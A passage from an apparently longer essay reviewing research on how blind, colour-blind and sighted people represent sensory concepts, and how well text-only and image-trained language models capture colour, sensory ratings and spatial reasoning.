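Other studies also suggest that people's senses influence which features of a thing come to mind. When Lenci and colleagues (2013) asked people to describe things such as a pencil, blind participants mentioned fewer perceptible features, such as being cylindrical, and more of what goes with the object, such as paper. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate 100 nouns from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience each thing through sight, touch and four other senses. These are the average ratings for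 sight and touch:

| | Sight | Touch |
|---|---|---|
| Blind participants | 4.09 | 3.35 |
| Sighted participants | 4.36 | 2.74 |

The two groups' ratings for sight did not differ reliably, though a study with only 17 people in each group could easily miss a small difference. The blind participants' ratings for touch were clearly higher, except for animals, which people seldom handle. The researchers asked how "people" experience things because they expected blind participants to answer 0 for sight if asked about themselves. The sight ratings therefore measure blind people's knowledge of human experience in general, which they know is mostly visual. But both groups were also rating people in general for touch, so the blind participants' higher ratings suggest that they drew partly on their own experience.

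### Gaps that knowing more facts might not close

If some of what sighted people know requires experience itself, we should look for differences that don't depend on knowing an obscure fact or remembering to consider colour. One candidate is that blind people are less likely to think of red as heavier than yellow. Barilari and colleagues asked 46 early-blind and 46 sighted people in Italy and Belgium which of the two colours is heavier. Their published statistics imply that about 42 of the sighted participants and about 31 of the blind participants chose red.

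The researchers also asked whether a boulder is sour or sweet. Both groups tended to choose sour, the blind group at least as often as the sighted group, so the blind participants were not simply reluctant to answer odd questions. A lack of salience is not a good explanation either, because the question about weight named both colours. Barilari and colleagues concluded that language can establish the association between colour and weight, and that seeing colours may strengthen it.

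This is some of the best evidence that experience makes a difference, but the blind and sighted people did not have the same information. Someone who has seen thousands of red and yellow things may have noticed, without putting it into words, which of them tend to be heavy or dark. A blind person who knew the same regularities might give the same answer. A difference in information might also explain Bedny and Kim's finding that the similarity of two colours had less influence on blind people's judgements of what counts as "redder". Blind people also differ more among themselves than sighted people do, as van Paridon and Lupyan confirmed for Saysani's colour scales, but this could equally well be because each has heard different remarks about colour.

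People with red-green colour blindness are a useful comparison because they can see but confuse some colours, such as red and brown or pink and grey. They also grow up with the same sayings and customs as everyone else. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) asked 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men which of 20 emotions they associated with each of 12 colours. About half of each group read the colours' names, and the rest saw coloured patches.

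Colour-blind men and men with ordinary colour vision associated similar emotions with colours. Their answers correlated at 0.82 for colour names and 0.80 for colour patches, and men with more severe colour blindness did not give more unusual answers. If the associations depended on how colours look, the groups should have differed, especially when they saw patches. The only sign that perception matters was that men with ordinary colour vision answered slightly more consistently across names and patches. It seems an adult can know which emotions a colour stands for without seeing it as most people do. But colour-blind men can usually name colours, so those who saw patches may have answered by thinking of the name. They also all had some experience of colour, so the study cannot show that a person with none would have the same associations.

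In earlier studies that Jonauskaite and colleagues review, colour-blind people arranged colour names by similarity much as other people do, including along a scale from red to green. When they arranged colour patches, that scale disappeared. The same people therefore knew by description that red and green are far apart, but could not see the difference well enough to use it. Their difficulty is in telling colours apart by looking, which learning more facts about colour would not fix.

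Never having seen or handled a thing also seems to affect how a person represents its shape. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 early-blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to convey words over a video call using only gestures, with six seconds for each word. Blind participants produced gestures as often as sighted ones for things that people handle, such as a spoon, but less often for animals and for large objects such as a bridge. They were also less likely to trace an outline in the air or to imitate an animal with their bodies. When participants listed features in words, the groups' answers had much in common but differed in detail, particularly about animals.

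A likely explanation is that a verbal description of a bridge does not give people a detailed enough sense of its shape to draw it in the air. But blind people have also never watched anyone else make such a gesture, so they may have known the shape but not the convention for gesturing it. Even if they did not know the shape, they might be able to learn it by handling a scale model. They would then need a picture-like representation, which touch can also provide, but not the felt quality of seeing.

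### Two stores of colour knowledge in the brain

Neuroscientists have found signs that sighted people store knowledge of colour in two forms. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang and colleagues compared the brain activity of blind and sighted people. In both groups, activity towards the front of the left temporal lobe reflected knowledge of the colours of objects. Activity in other regions did so only in sighted people. The researchers concluded that both groups have a store of knowledge derived from language and reasoning, and that sighted people also have one derived from the senses, which blind people lack for colour.

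Not all words for visible things produce this pattern. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025) scanned blind and sighted people while they made fine distinctions between the meanings of words, such as "flash" and "sparkle", or between animals. They found no especially large differences between the groups anywhere in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In sighted people, the early visual areas were no more active during spoken words than at rest, or were even less active. The researchers acknowledge that some earlier studies found responses to colour words in the visual areas of sighted but not blind people, and say it is unclear why colour should be different.

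People may know the brightness and rhythm of a sparkle in a form that does not depend on sight, whereas the hue of a tomato has no counterpart in touch or hearing. A separate visual store might then help explain why blind people in Connolly's experiment overlooked colours they knew. When a sighted person thinks of a tomato, its colour may come to mind along with its shape, while a blind person has to recall the colour as a separate fact. But brain scans cannot show whether the felt quality of red contributes to this, because a store built through seeing would also contain information about colours and a picture-like representation of them.

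## How much of the senses can a model learn from text alone?

Unlike a person born blind, a text-only model cannot learn from touch, hearing or smell. Anything it has learned about how a rhino looks or coffee smells comes from what people have written. Testing such a model therefore gives a minimum for how much sensory information written language holds, since a better model might extract more from the same text.

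Researchers usually compare a model's answers with people's, and the two might differ for several reasons. The model may lack the information. It may have the information but use it only when a question is directly about the senses. Or it may give a wrong answer for another reason, such as using a rating scale oddly. Only missing information would show a limit to what text can teach.

### Comparing two arrangements of colours

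Nobody can lay a person's experience of red beside a model's vector for "red" and see whether they match. What researchers can compare is how each relates to other colours. They list how different every two colours look to people, list how far apart the model's vectors for the same colours are, and check whether the lists agree. They call this representational similarity analysis. Here is an example with four colours and invented distances:

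| Pair | Distance for people (0 to 10) | Distance in the model (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 2 | 0.20 |
| green, blue | 4 | 0.25 |
| orange, green | 7 | 0.50 |
| red, blue | 8 | 0.30 |
| red, green | 9 | 0.40 |
| orange, blue | 10 | 0.60 |

The two scales differ, so only the order matters. In both lists, red and orange are the closest pair, and orange and blue are the furthest apart. The lists differ most on orange and green, the third-closest pair for people but the second-furthest in the model.

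One way to score the agreement is to take two rows at a time and check whether both lists put the same pair closer together. Six rows give 15 comparisons. The lists agree on 13 and disagree on 2, so the score, called Kendall's correlation, is (13 − 2) / 15, or about 0.73. A score of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Spearman's correlation, another common measure, gives 0.83 for the same lists, so scores from studies that use different measures are not directly comparable.

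A high score means the model has the relations between colours roughly right. It doesn't show what any colour looks like, and neither did the colour wheel that Marmor obtained from blind students.

### Colours, directions and sounds

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used this method on BERT and two similar models, all trained on text alone. They represented human colour perception with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. Using the names that 51 English speakers had given to 330 colour samples, they placed each of 18 common colour words at the average position of the samples given that name.

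The researchers compared all 153 pairs of eighteen colour words. When they took BERT's vectors for the words from ordinary sentences, the distances between the vectors had a Kendall correlation of at most 0.26 with the perceptual distances between the colours. This correlation is modest, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the method alone did not produce it. Simple counts of neighbouring words gave lower correlations, from 0.11 to 0.17. The models mostly captured broad groupings, with violet near purple and lavender and far from olive and grey, but not the finer order within each group.

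A model that has learned how colours or directions relate to one another should need only a few labelled examples to work out the rest, just as a lost hiker who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early text-only models from OpenAI. They represented each colour as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and each direction as the position of a 1 in a grid of zeros. The prompt gave the correct names for some colours or directions, such as shades of red, and the model had to name a different one, such as navy blue.

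GPT-3 could have seen tables of colour codes on the web. Patel and Pavlick therefore also tested it in "rotated" worlds, where every word had the wrong code or position but the relations between words stayed the same, and in scrambled worlds, where the relations were gone too. These are the shares of GPT-3's first answers that were correct:

| | True world | Rotated world | Scrambled world |
|---|---|---|---|
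| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, which memorised codes cannot explain. But it was still wrong most of the time, even with generous scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". The much smaller GPT-2 models did little or no better than guessing among the direction words.

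*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). The researchers specified each item in text, such as the code web pages use for a colour, and had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar two items were. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's for pitch (up to 0.92), loudness and colour. The best correlations were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42). But people don't agree much about consonants either. Ratings from one half of the human participants correlated at only 0.46 with ratings from the other half.

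Maps of the models' ratings showed the colour wheel and a spiral of musical notes in which notes an octave apart lie close together. But some of this structure could come from theory. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings by referring to octaves and frequency ratios, and a person deaf from birth who had studied acoustics could presumably use the same theory to give similar ratings.

GPT-4 also made some clear errors. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and models to name 330 colours, choosing from a list of 15 names. GPT-4 chose "turquoise" more often than any other name for 46 of the colours, while people did so for only 15. These count as errors because the task was to pick the best English name, and English speakers decide what that is. In Russian, however, GPT-4 divided light blue from dark blue much as Russian speakers do. It had therefore learned a lot about how each language divides up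 colours, but not every boundary.

Later models do not match colour perception much more closely, at least among small models that researchers can inspect. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined five text-only models, using thousands of colour descriptions in several languages. The match with CIELAB was weak, mostly below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was best in the early layers, the first of the stages in which a model processes text. For most descriptions, it had fallen by about 80% by the last layer, just before the model produces its next word. Descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had a peak match three to four times higher than those that did not, such as "dull teal".

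The information can be present even when the match is weak. Loyola and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one model's internal numbers, and it separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may have needed little more than information about which words go with warm colours.

### Rating 4,442 words

Colour is an unusual case, because people have names, codes and a whole science for it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, investigated a much wider vocabulary. They took ratings of 4,442 English words from two large surveys of people, with 829 and 3,500 participants, and had four models rate the same words: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered 18 dimensions of three kinds:

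- *Non-sensory:* how good, exciting, controllable, large, masculine or feminine, concrete and easy to imagine the thing is.
- *Sensory:* how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- *Motor:* how much people experience it through actions of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head.

People disagree about such things, so the researchers used their disagreement as a standard. For each dimension they calculated how closely one person's ratings correlated with another's, and how closely a model's correlated with a person's. This table counts the dimensions on which the model's ratings were not detectably further from a person's than people's are from each other's:

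| | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is fairly easy to meet because each person's ratings include personal quirks, so ratings near the average of many people can agree with an individual's better than another individual's do. GPT-4's ratings did so for sight, touch and actions of the hands and arms. The other three models did not meet even this standard on any sensory or motor dimension.

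Xu, Peng and colleagues also compared similarity structures, because ratings on one dimension at a time can be misleading. Pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is much more like noodles when taste and appearance are included. By this measure, too, all four models matched people best on the non-sensory dimensions. The match was slightly worse on the sensory dimensions and far worse on the motor ones for OpenAI's models, and much worse on both for Google's.

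The researchers suggest two reasons for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, which would leave that information out of the text, or knowledge of actions may depend more on having a body. The ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because a model without a body also has only text to learn about movement from.

People and models also answered slightly different questions. The survey participants rated how much they themselves experienced things through each sense or action. The models responded that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers changed the question to how much "human beings" do. A person could answer by thinking of a flower and noticing what came to mind, but a model had to estimate what people would report, so a mismatch with the human ratings is more like a factual error about human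 beings.

### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were trained only on text. Xu, Peng and colleagues reasoned that if images help, the newer models should improve most on dimensions closely related to sight. In people's ratings, things that are easy to imagine also tend to be things people see (a correlation of 0.69), but taste is almost unrelated to sight (0.01).

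The improvement did follow this pattern. A dimension's connection with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. Touch was among the dimensions that benefited, perhaps because people can often see an object's shape and texture.

But the models in each pair differed in much more than images, including their text and training methods, and the companies published few details. The researchers collected the OpenAI ratings in mid-2023, so the results describe old models. Gemini's results also count against the idea that pictures close the gap, because it had trained on images and still did not reach the human standard for sight. Xu, Peng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore explain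 much of GPT-4's advantage. Marjieh and colleagues had already reached that conclusion about their own tests, in which GPT-4 improved on its predecessors no more for colour than for pitch or taste.

Whether images help models to solve problems is a separate matter from whether they bring ratings closer to people's.

### Missing knowledge or a different way of answering?

Further training can show whether a model that gives poor ratings lacks the relevant knowledge. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, began with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that can process images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with people's ratings, no better than random answers. They then trained it on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The match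 between its pattern of similarities among words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and the correlation for sight rose to at least 0.56.

Ratings of one set of words contain little information about how the things named by other words look or smell. The model must already have had much of that information, and the training must have taught it to express it as ratings. Training on Dutch ratings also greatly improved the model's English ratings. Training on similar material in a question-and-answer format improved them much less, which again suggests that part of the original problem was the rating task. A poor match with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that text failed to convey something.

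Colour is a better candidate for missing knowledge. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3, a text-only model from Meta. They used the model's internal numbers for written definitions of objects to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and people's own consistency limited the possible accuracy to about 68%. The largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape. Predictions from the same model correlated strongly with people's ratings on other questions, such as how fast or large various animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82.

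The researchers compare this with blind people's knowledge, which is also weakest on colour. However, the human participants had seen pictures of the objects, which gave them information that the definitions lacked, such as the colour of a particular sofa. The model's internal numbers for a definition may also leave out facts that it would give if asked directly, as the text-only version of GPT-4 gave the colour of an aardvark.

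*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models and people differ in what they associate with words. The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in early 2026. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract words, such as "justice", following instructions that psychologists had earlier given to people. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensing and action, emotions and inner states, social matters, and associations between words. A model scored well if, for example, it listed feelings for the same words as people did.

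The models' answers correlated with people's at 0.37 at most, whereas the researchers estimate that the answers of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the correlations were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The models' answers included too many word associations and too few mentions of emotions and inner states. They were more like one another than like people's answers, and larger models did no better.

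The result was very different when the same models rated nouns directly on 14 dimensions, such as colour, sound and emotion. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.89 between people, and larger models came closer to the human ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have most of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when answering freely. They also searched inside two small models for components whose activity followed people's ratings. For most dimensions, including sensory ones that those models rated poorly, the best component correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of many candidates probably inflates these figures somewhat.

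The gap in free answers is real, but it is poor evidence about the limits of text, because the leading models had also trained on images and no picture would show what "justice" means. It is also unclear whether the models' lists are worse. Associating justice with courts and laws is not a mistake, even if most people would also mention anger or relief.

If models have sensory information that they do not normally use, the right prompt might bring it out. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested this in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, using Qwen3, a family of text-only models from Alibaba. They gave the model picture captions, either alone or with an instruction to imagine seeing what the caption described, and let it continue writing. For each caption, they then found which other captions were closest to it in the model, and which other pictures were closest to the picture it described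 in a model trained only on images.

The two sets of neighbours overlapped more when the prompt included the instruction to "see". For example, one caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without the instruction, Qwen3 wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to "see", Qwen3 described the rice, the omelette and the sauce, and the neighbours were other plates of food. An instruction to "hear" likewise moved the model closer to one that had learned from sounds.

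The effect depended on the model writing text. When the researchers measured the model beforehand, the instructions made the match worse. Removing sensory words from the generated text also reduced the match, as did adding random visual words to the captions. Qwen3 therefore needed words that suited the particular scene, and it could supply them without having processed any image. The instruction could not have added facts about fried rice, so it must have brought out information the model already had.

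### Why is "math" blue?

Some questions about colour have no correct answer that a text could state. In a 2025 study, researchers asked people and GPT-3.5 to match a dozen colours to words with no standard colour, including emotions, numbers, school subjects and invented words such as "gricker". Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) reports that the participants included more than 500 men with ordinary colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men, and that the researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question over 100 times.

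For a typical word, between 20% and 40% of people chose the same colour, compared with about 8% by chance. They most often chose blue for "math" and grey for "gricker". The colour-blind men's answers were very similar to the other men's. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, and it too gave blue for "math", but it gave green for "gricker". Overall, its answers differed more from those of either group of men than the two groups' answers differed from each other. It did particularly badly with opposites. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", whereas GPT-3.5 most often gave purple, which is close to its original answer of blue.

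*Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, the researchers' summary for the Cognitive Science Society, also describes how people and GPT-3.5 explained colour metaphors. The people often referred to their own experience of colour, and painters gave the explanations richest in perceptual detail. GPT-3.5 often failed when it had to explain its choices or interpret an unfamiliar phrase, such as "a very pink party". The researchers take this as evidence that experience of colour enriches people's understanding of colour words, although much of that understanding comes from associations in language.

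The results don't require that conclusion. Painters have seen and mixed more colours than most people, but they have also talked and read more about them. GPT-3.5 was a weak model by later standards, and its trouble with opposites and explanations may have come from a general weakness in reasoning. Newer models may also choose colours more like people do. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colours go with various concepts correlated strongly with people's, though GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text.

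Colour-blind men answered similarly to other men, which fits what Jonauskaite and colleagues found for colours and emotions. Both findings are limited because colour-blind men do see some colours. People blind from birth would be a better comparison, because they share the others' language and upbringing but have never seen a colour. If they also chose grey for "gricker", GPT-3.5's lack of colour experience could not explain why it answered differently.

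## Does giving a model images or a body improve its reasoning?

Learning from images should make a model better at describing photographs, but it is less obvious that it should help with questions stated entirely in words, such as where a walker ends up after a series of turns. Any improvement on those questions might come from the model having experienced something, or only from the images containing information missing from its text.

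### Questions about pictures

Training on images helps models answer questions about pictures. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared models trained on text and images with models trained on text alone. After both kinds were further trained to answer questions about pictures, the ones that had learned from both text and images did better. Models trained on images still do not name colours quite as people do. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report that a model called Molmo gave typical colours the same names as people 98% of the time. On a fuller set of 330 colours, its names matched those from two computer simulations of human colour naming only 82% to 83% of the time.

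Text-only training can also improve answers to picture questions, because part of the difficulty is in the reasoning. The company Mistral used text problems to further train models that can process images. *Magistral* (2025) reports that this raised their score on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, by 5%, to 70%. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found that text-only training improved a model's reasoning about sounds and images but made its perception worse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that when researchers at Meta kept the amount of image data fixed and added more and more text, answers to every kind of picture question improved.

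*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) separates perception from reasoning by pairing each diagram with a written description that contains everything needed to answer the question. If a model can answer from the description but not from the diagram, it has trouble reading the diagram.

### Questions stated wholly in words

One might expect images to help with verbal tasks too, since a picture can hold so much information. Chalmers noted in 2023 that the effect seemed surprisingly small. His main evidence was OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision. These are some of them:

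| Exam | With vision | Without vision |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 163 | 161 |
| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 |
| GRE Verbal (out of 170) | 169 | 165 |
| AMC 10, school mathematics (out of 150) | 30 | 36 |
| AMC 12, school mathematics (out of 150) | 60 | 48 |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 77% | 77% |

Chalmers suggests that the small advantages may come from facts in the training images that the text lacked. Some may instead arise because OpenAI supplied images for questions that required them, and only the version with vision could use the diagrams.

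Adding images to a model's training can make it worse at verbal tasks. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that training models to handle images considerably reduced their performance on text-only tasks in Basque, and that including text-only examples recovered only part of the loss. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a slight decline in language scores and attributes it largely to the text that accompanies images, which differs from ordinary writing. Differences between models trained with and without images may therefore partly reflect differences in the text they were trained on.

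*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received images with some of the text, and the other received blank filler instead. On 15 general tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and coding, the two did almost equally well on average. On 15 tests of spatial reasoning, also posed in words, the largest model trained with images scored 44.25% and its partner scored 39.87%. Model size mattered far more, since the smallest model trained with filler scored 15.10%.

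The advantage was most consistent on tasks that involve tracking or updating an arrangement. Averaged over the largest pair's training, images added 2.9 percentage points for locating objects, 3.0 for navigation and 5.2 for planning. For spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge, the average difference was no more than 0.6 points either way. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can often solve these problems using rules or facts expressed in language.

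The planning tasks included Blocksworld, in which a model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. One illegal move makes the whole plan fail. The largest model trained with images solved 27.6% of the problems, compared with 21.0% for its partner. The model with images more often broke a rule (882 failures against 427), for example by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. Its partner more often produced a legal plan that did not reach the goal (1,121 against 523), usually because the plan was too short. Images may have helped the model work out what arrangement to aim for, but they did not stop it from breaking the rules for moving blocks.

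These results come from one pair of models at each of six sizes, and the model with images did better on spatial reasoning at only five of them. Even the largest model was small by current standards, using just three billion parameters at a time. The experiment is good evidence that images can help with some verbal tasks, but weaker evidence about how much they would help a leading model.

### Frying fish and folded rectangles

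Spatial puzzles cover only a small part of what people learn through their senses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested 30 models on sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, using two tasks without pictures.

The first task used 349 sets of three words, each consisting of a sensory adjective, a synonym and an antonym, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passed if its vector for "small" was closer to "little" than to "big", so guessing would be right half the time. Here are the results for five of the models:

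| | All senses | Visual words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text only) | 72.21% | 70.44% | 74.66% |
| VisualBERT (BERT with image training) | 64.18% | 65.52% | 62.33% |
| CLIP (learned by matching images to captions) | 71.06% | 75.37% | 65.07% |
| Qwen2-7B (text only) | 63.32% | 58.62% | 69.86% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct (Qwen2 with image training) | 63.04% | 58.62% | 69.18% |

BERT had the highest overall accuracy in the study, even though it was years old and trained only on text. CLIP did best on visual words, where images should help most. But the task is an imperfect measure of sensory knowledge, because models tended to place words close together if they were spelled similarly or were similarly common. As a result, many put "sugarless" nearer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". A model could make that mistake and still correctly identify which drinks are sweet.

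The second task had 1,400 multiple-choice questions. One asked whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and another asked what shape results from folding a rectangle so that its top and bottom edges meet. Yang and colleagues compared four text-only models with versions that were also trained on images. The image-trained versions did better in all four cases, but only by 2.32 percentage points on average, which the researchers did not consider a clear advantage.

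The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the questions correctly, while people answered 86%. Models did worst on the visual questions, where the text-only Qwen-Max had the highest model score at 61%, compared with 85% for people. On questions about the other senses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and people scored 88%, though the model had never touched, tasted or smelled anything.

The hardest visual questions involved shapes and positions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that if the numeral 3 is cut in half horizontally, the bottom half opens upward, when it actually opens to the left. Yang and colleagues intended such questions to require sensory experience, but a model could also work out the answer from the coordinates of the curve, so a wrong answer might reflect poor reasoning rather than a lack of sensory experience. Further training on questions of this kind raised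 GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 58% to 79% but did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Information, experience or a better strategy?

In all these comparisons, the models trained on images had also received more information. Chalmers argues that this extra information probably explains the whole difference, so he expects a powerful text-only model to do just as well if given all the image data as text. He accepts that the data would still come from cameras, giving the model an indirect connection to the senses. Wu and colleagues' experiment does not test his prediction, because blank filler removes the information in an image instead of converting it to text.

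Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, came closer to matching the information. They trained a small model to solve written puzzles about coloured shapes. For example, the model might be told that there is a red circle and a green triangle, and that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, then asked which item is red. It trained on puzzles with up to eight shapes and solved those perfectly, but its accuracy averaged only 37.2% on longer ones. The researchers then trained it further with images of the shapes in place of the descriptions, and later with a mixture of images and text. The model still never trained on more than eight shapes, but its accuracy on the longer written puzzles rose to 69.5%.

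Buzeta and colleagues traced the gain to a change in how the model solved the puzzles. New knowledge cannot explain it, because the images contained no facts about the world that could help with the written puzzles. When trained on text, the model tracked each shape's place in the list, a shortcut that fails when the list is longer than any in training. In an image, a shape can appear anywhere, so the model had to link each colour directly to its shape. It still did this when it returned to text. Adding meaningless filler to the written puzzles also raised accuracy, to 57.5%, and combining filler with images raised it to 83.6%.

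Two models can therefore have the same relevant facts and still perform differently, because the format of their training led them to different strategies. This does not refute Chalmers, whose prediction covers only powerful models and assumes text that spells out the entire image. A written list of every pixel would also put the shapes in unpredictable places, so it might disrupt the shortcut just as well.

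Image training can also affect a model's internal processing when it reasons about text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten multimodal models in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal numbers for text and for images, which gives a direction in the space of those numbers. They then removed the part of the model's internal state along that direction while it answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following routes described in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on simple true-or-false logic rose by 5.6 points. Removing random directions had no comparable effect.

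Chameleon-7B evidently uses something it acquired or strengthened through image training, but this does not mean that images made it better at following routes. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus may struggle without one, yet be no better at arithmetic than people who learned on paper. Training on text alone can also produce some of the same structure. When Zhang and colleagues took the direction from a multimodal Qwen model and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, a related text-only model, accuracy fell by 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on the comparison tasks.

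These experiments are relevant to a puzzle that Chalmers leaves open. It seems natural that a multimodal model could have a full sensory concept of red and a text-only model could not. But if a powerful text-only model can process a written-out image almost as well as a multimodal model processes the original, it is hard to see why such a small difference should give only the multimodal model sensory concepts or experiences. Chalmers considers three possible answers:

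1. Neither kind of model can have sensory concepts or experiences.
2. Both kinds can have them, at least when the text-only model is processing written-out images.
3. Only multimodal models have them, because images and text play different functional roles in these systems.

Chalmers leans tentatively towards thinking that both text-only and multimodal models can have sensory concepts, because being so good at processing images written out as text might count as a kind of sensing. The experiments with shapes and routes suggest that images change how present models process information, so it remains possible that only multimodal models have such concepts. But the text-only Qwen model already had part of the relevant structure, and neither experiment tests whether a model has a sensory concept of red, let alone an experience of it.

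### Adapting a language model to control a robot

A robot's own movements change what its sensors register, so a body adds something that a collection of images does not. Critics of AI such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus have argued that systems without bodies lack know-how, which is practical knowledge such as how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers thinks the gap is smaller than it appears. He says researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt the internal representations of text-only models to control a body, with only brief further training. He thinks this may mean that text already conveys much of the background that physical skill requires.

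However, Chalmers does not name any study of robots. To assess the claim, we would need to know how much of a robot's skill came from the original text and how much from the further training. Text may be a poor source of knowledge about movement, since the models that Xu, Peng and colleagues tested did badly at rating which parts of the body people use.

A language model might write a perfect plan for stacking blocks, but a robot also has to find the blocks, grip them and notice if one slips. It needs sensors for this however its controller was trained, because text written earlier can't show where a block is now. Whether the controller must also have learned directly from sensors is an open question. Researchers could test this by training one model on a robot's camera images and joint positions and another on the same data written out as text, then having both control the same robot.

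### Why a camera would not settle what felt quality does

If a model with a camera reasoned much better than one without, the camera would have given it more information, and perhaps a better way to represent space or solve problems. Buzeta and colleagues explained their model's improvement by examining how it linked colours to shapes, and their explanation would be just as good if the model experienced nothing.

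If the camera made no difference, this would not show that felt quality is useless either. The comparison would test the effect of having experiences only if one model had them and the other did not, and adding a camera might not create that difference. Even if only the model with the camera had experiences, the other might have reached the same answers in a different way. A person may find their way home by picturing the streets, and the picture may help them even though a navigation program can find the way by adding up distances.

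## What happens to human reasoning and action when an experience is missing?

We don't know whether language models experience anything, but people clearly do, and they can say when an experience is missing. A few rare conditions remove an experience but leave much of what normally accompanies it. None of them removes only the felt quality, so in each case we need to ask what else is missing.

| | What is missing | What remains |
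|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Reported experience in part of the visual field, and most of the detail of sight | Some ability to locate things and tell them apart |
| Aphantasia | Voluntary mental pictures | Sight, and knowledge of how things look |
| Complete colour blindness | Colour signals from the eye, and colour experience | Sight in shades of grey |
| Insensitivity to pain from birth | Warning signals from the body, and pain itself | Knowledge of what injures people |
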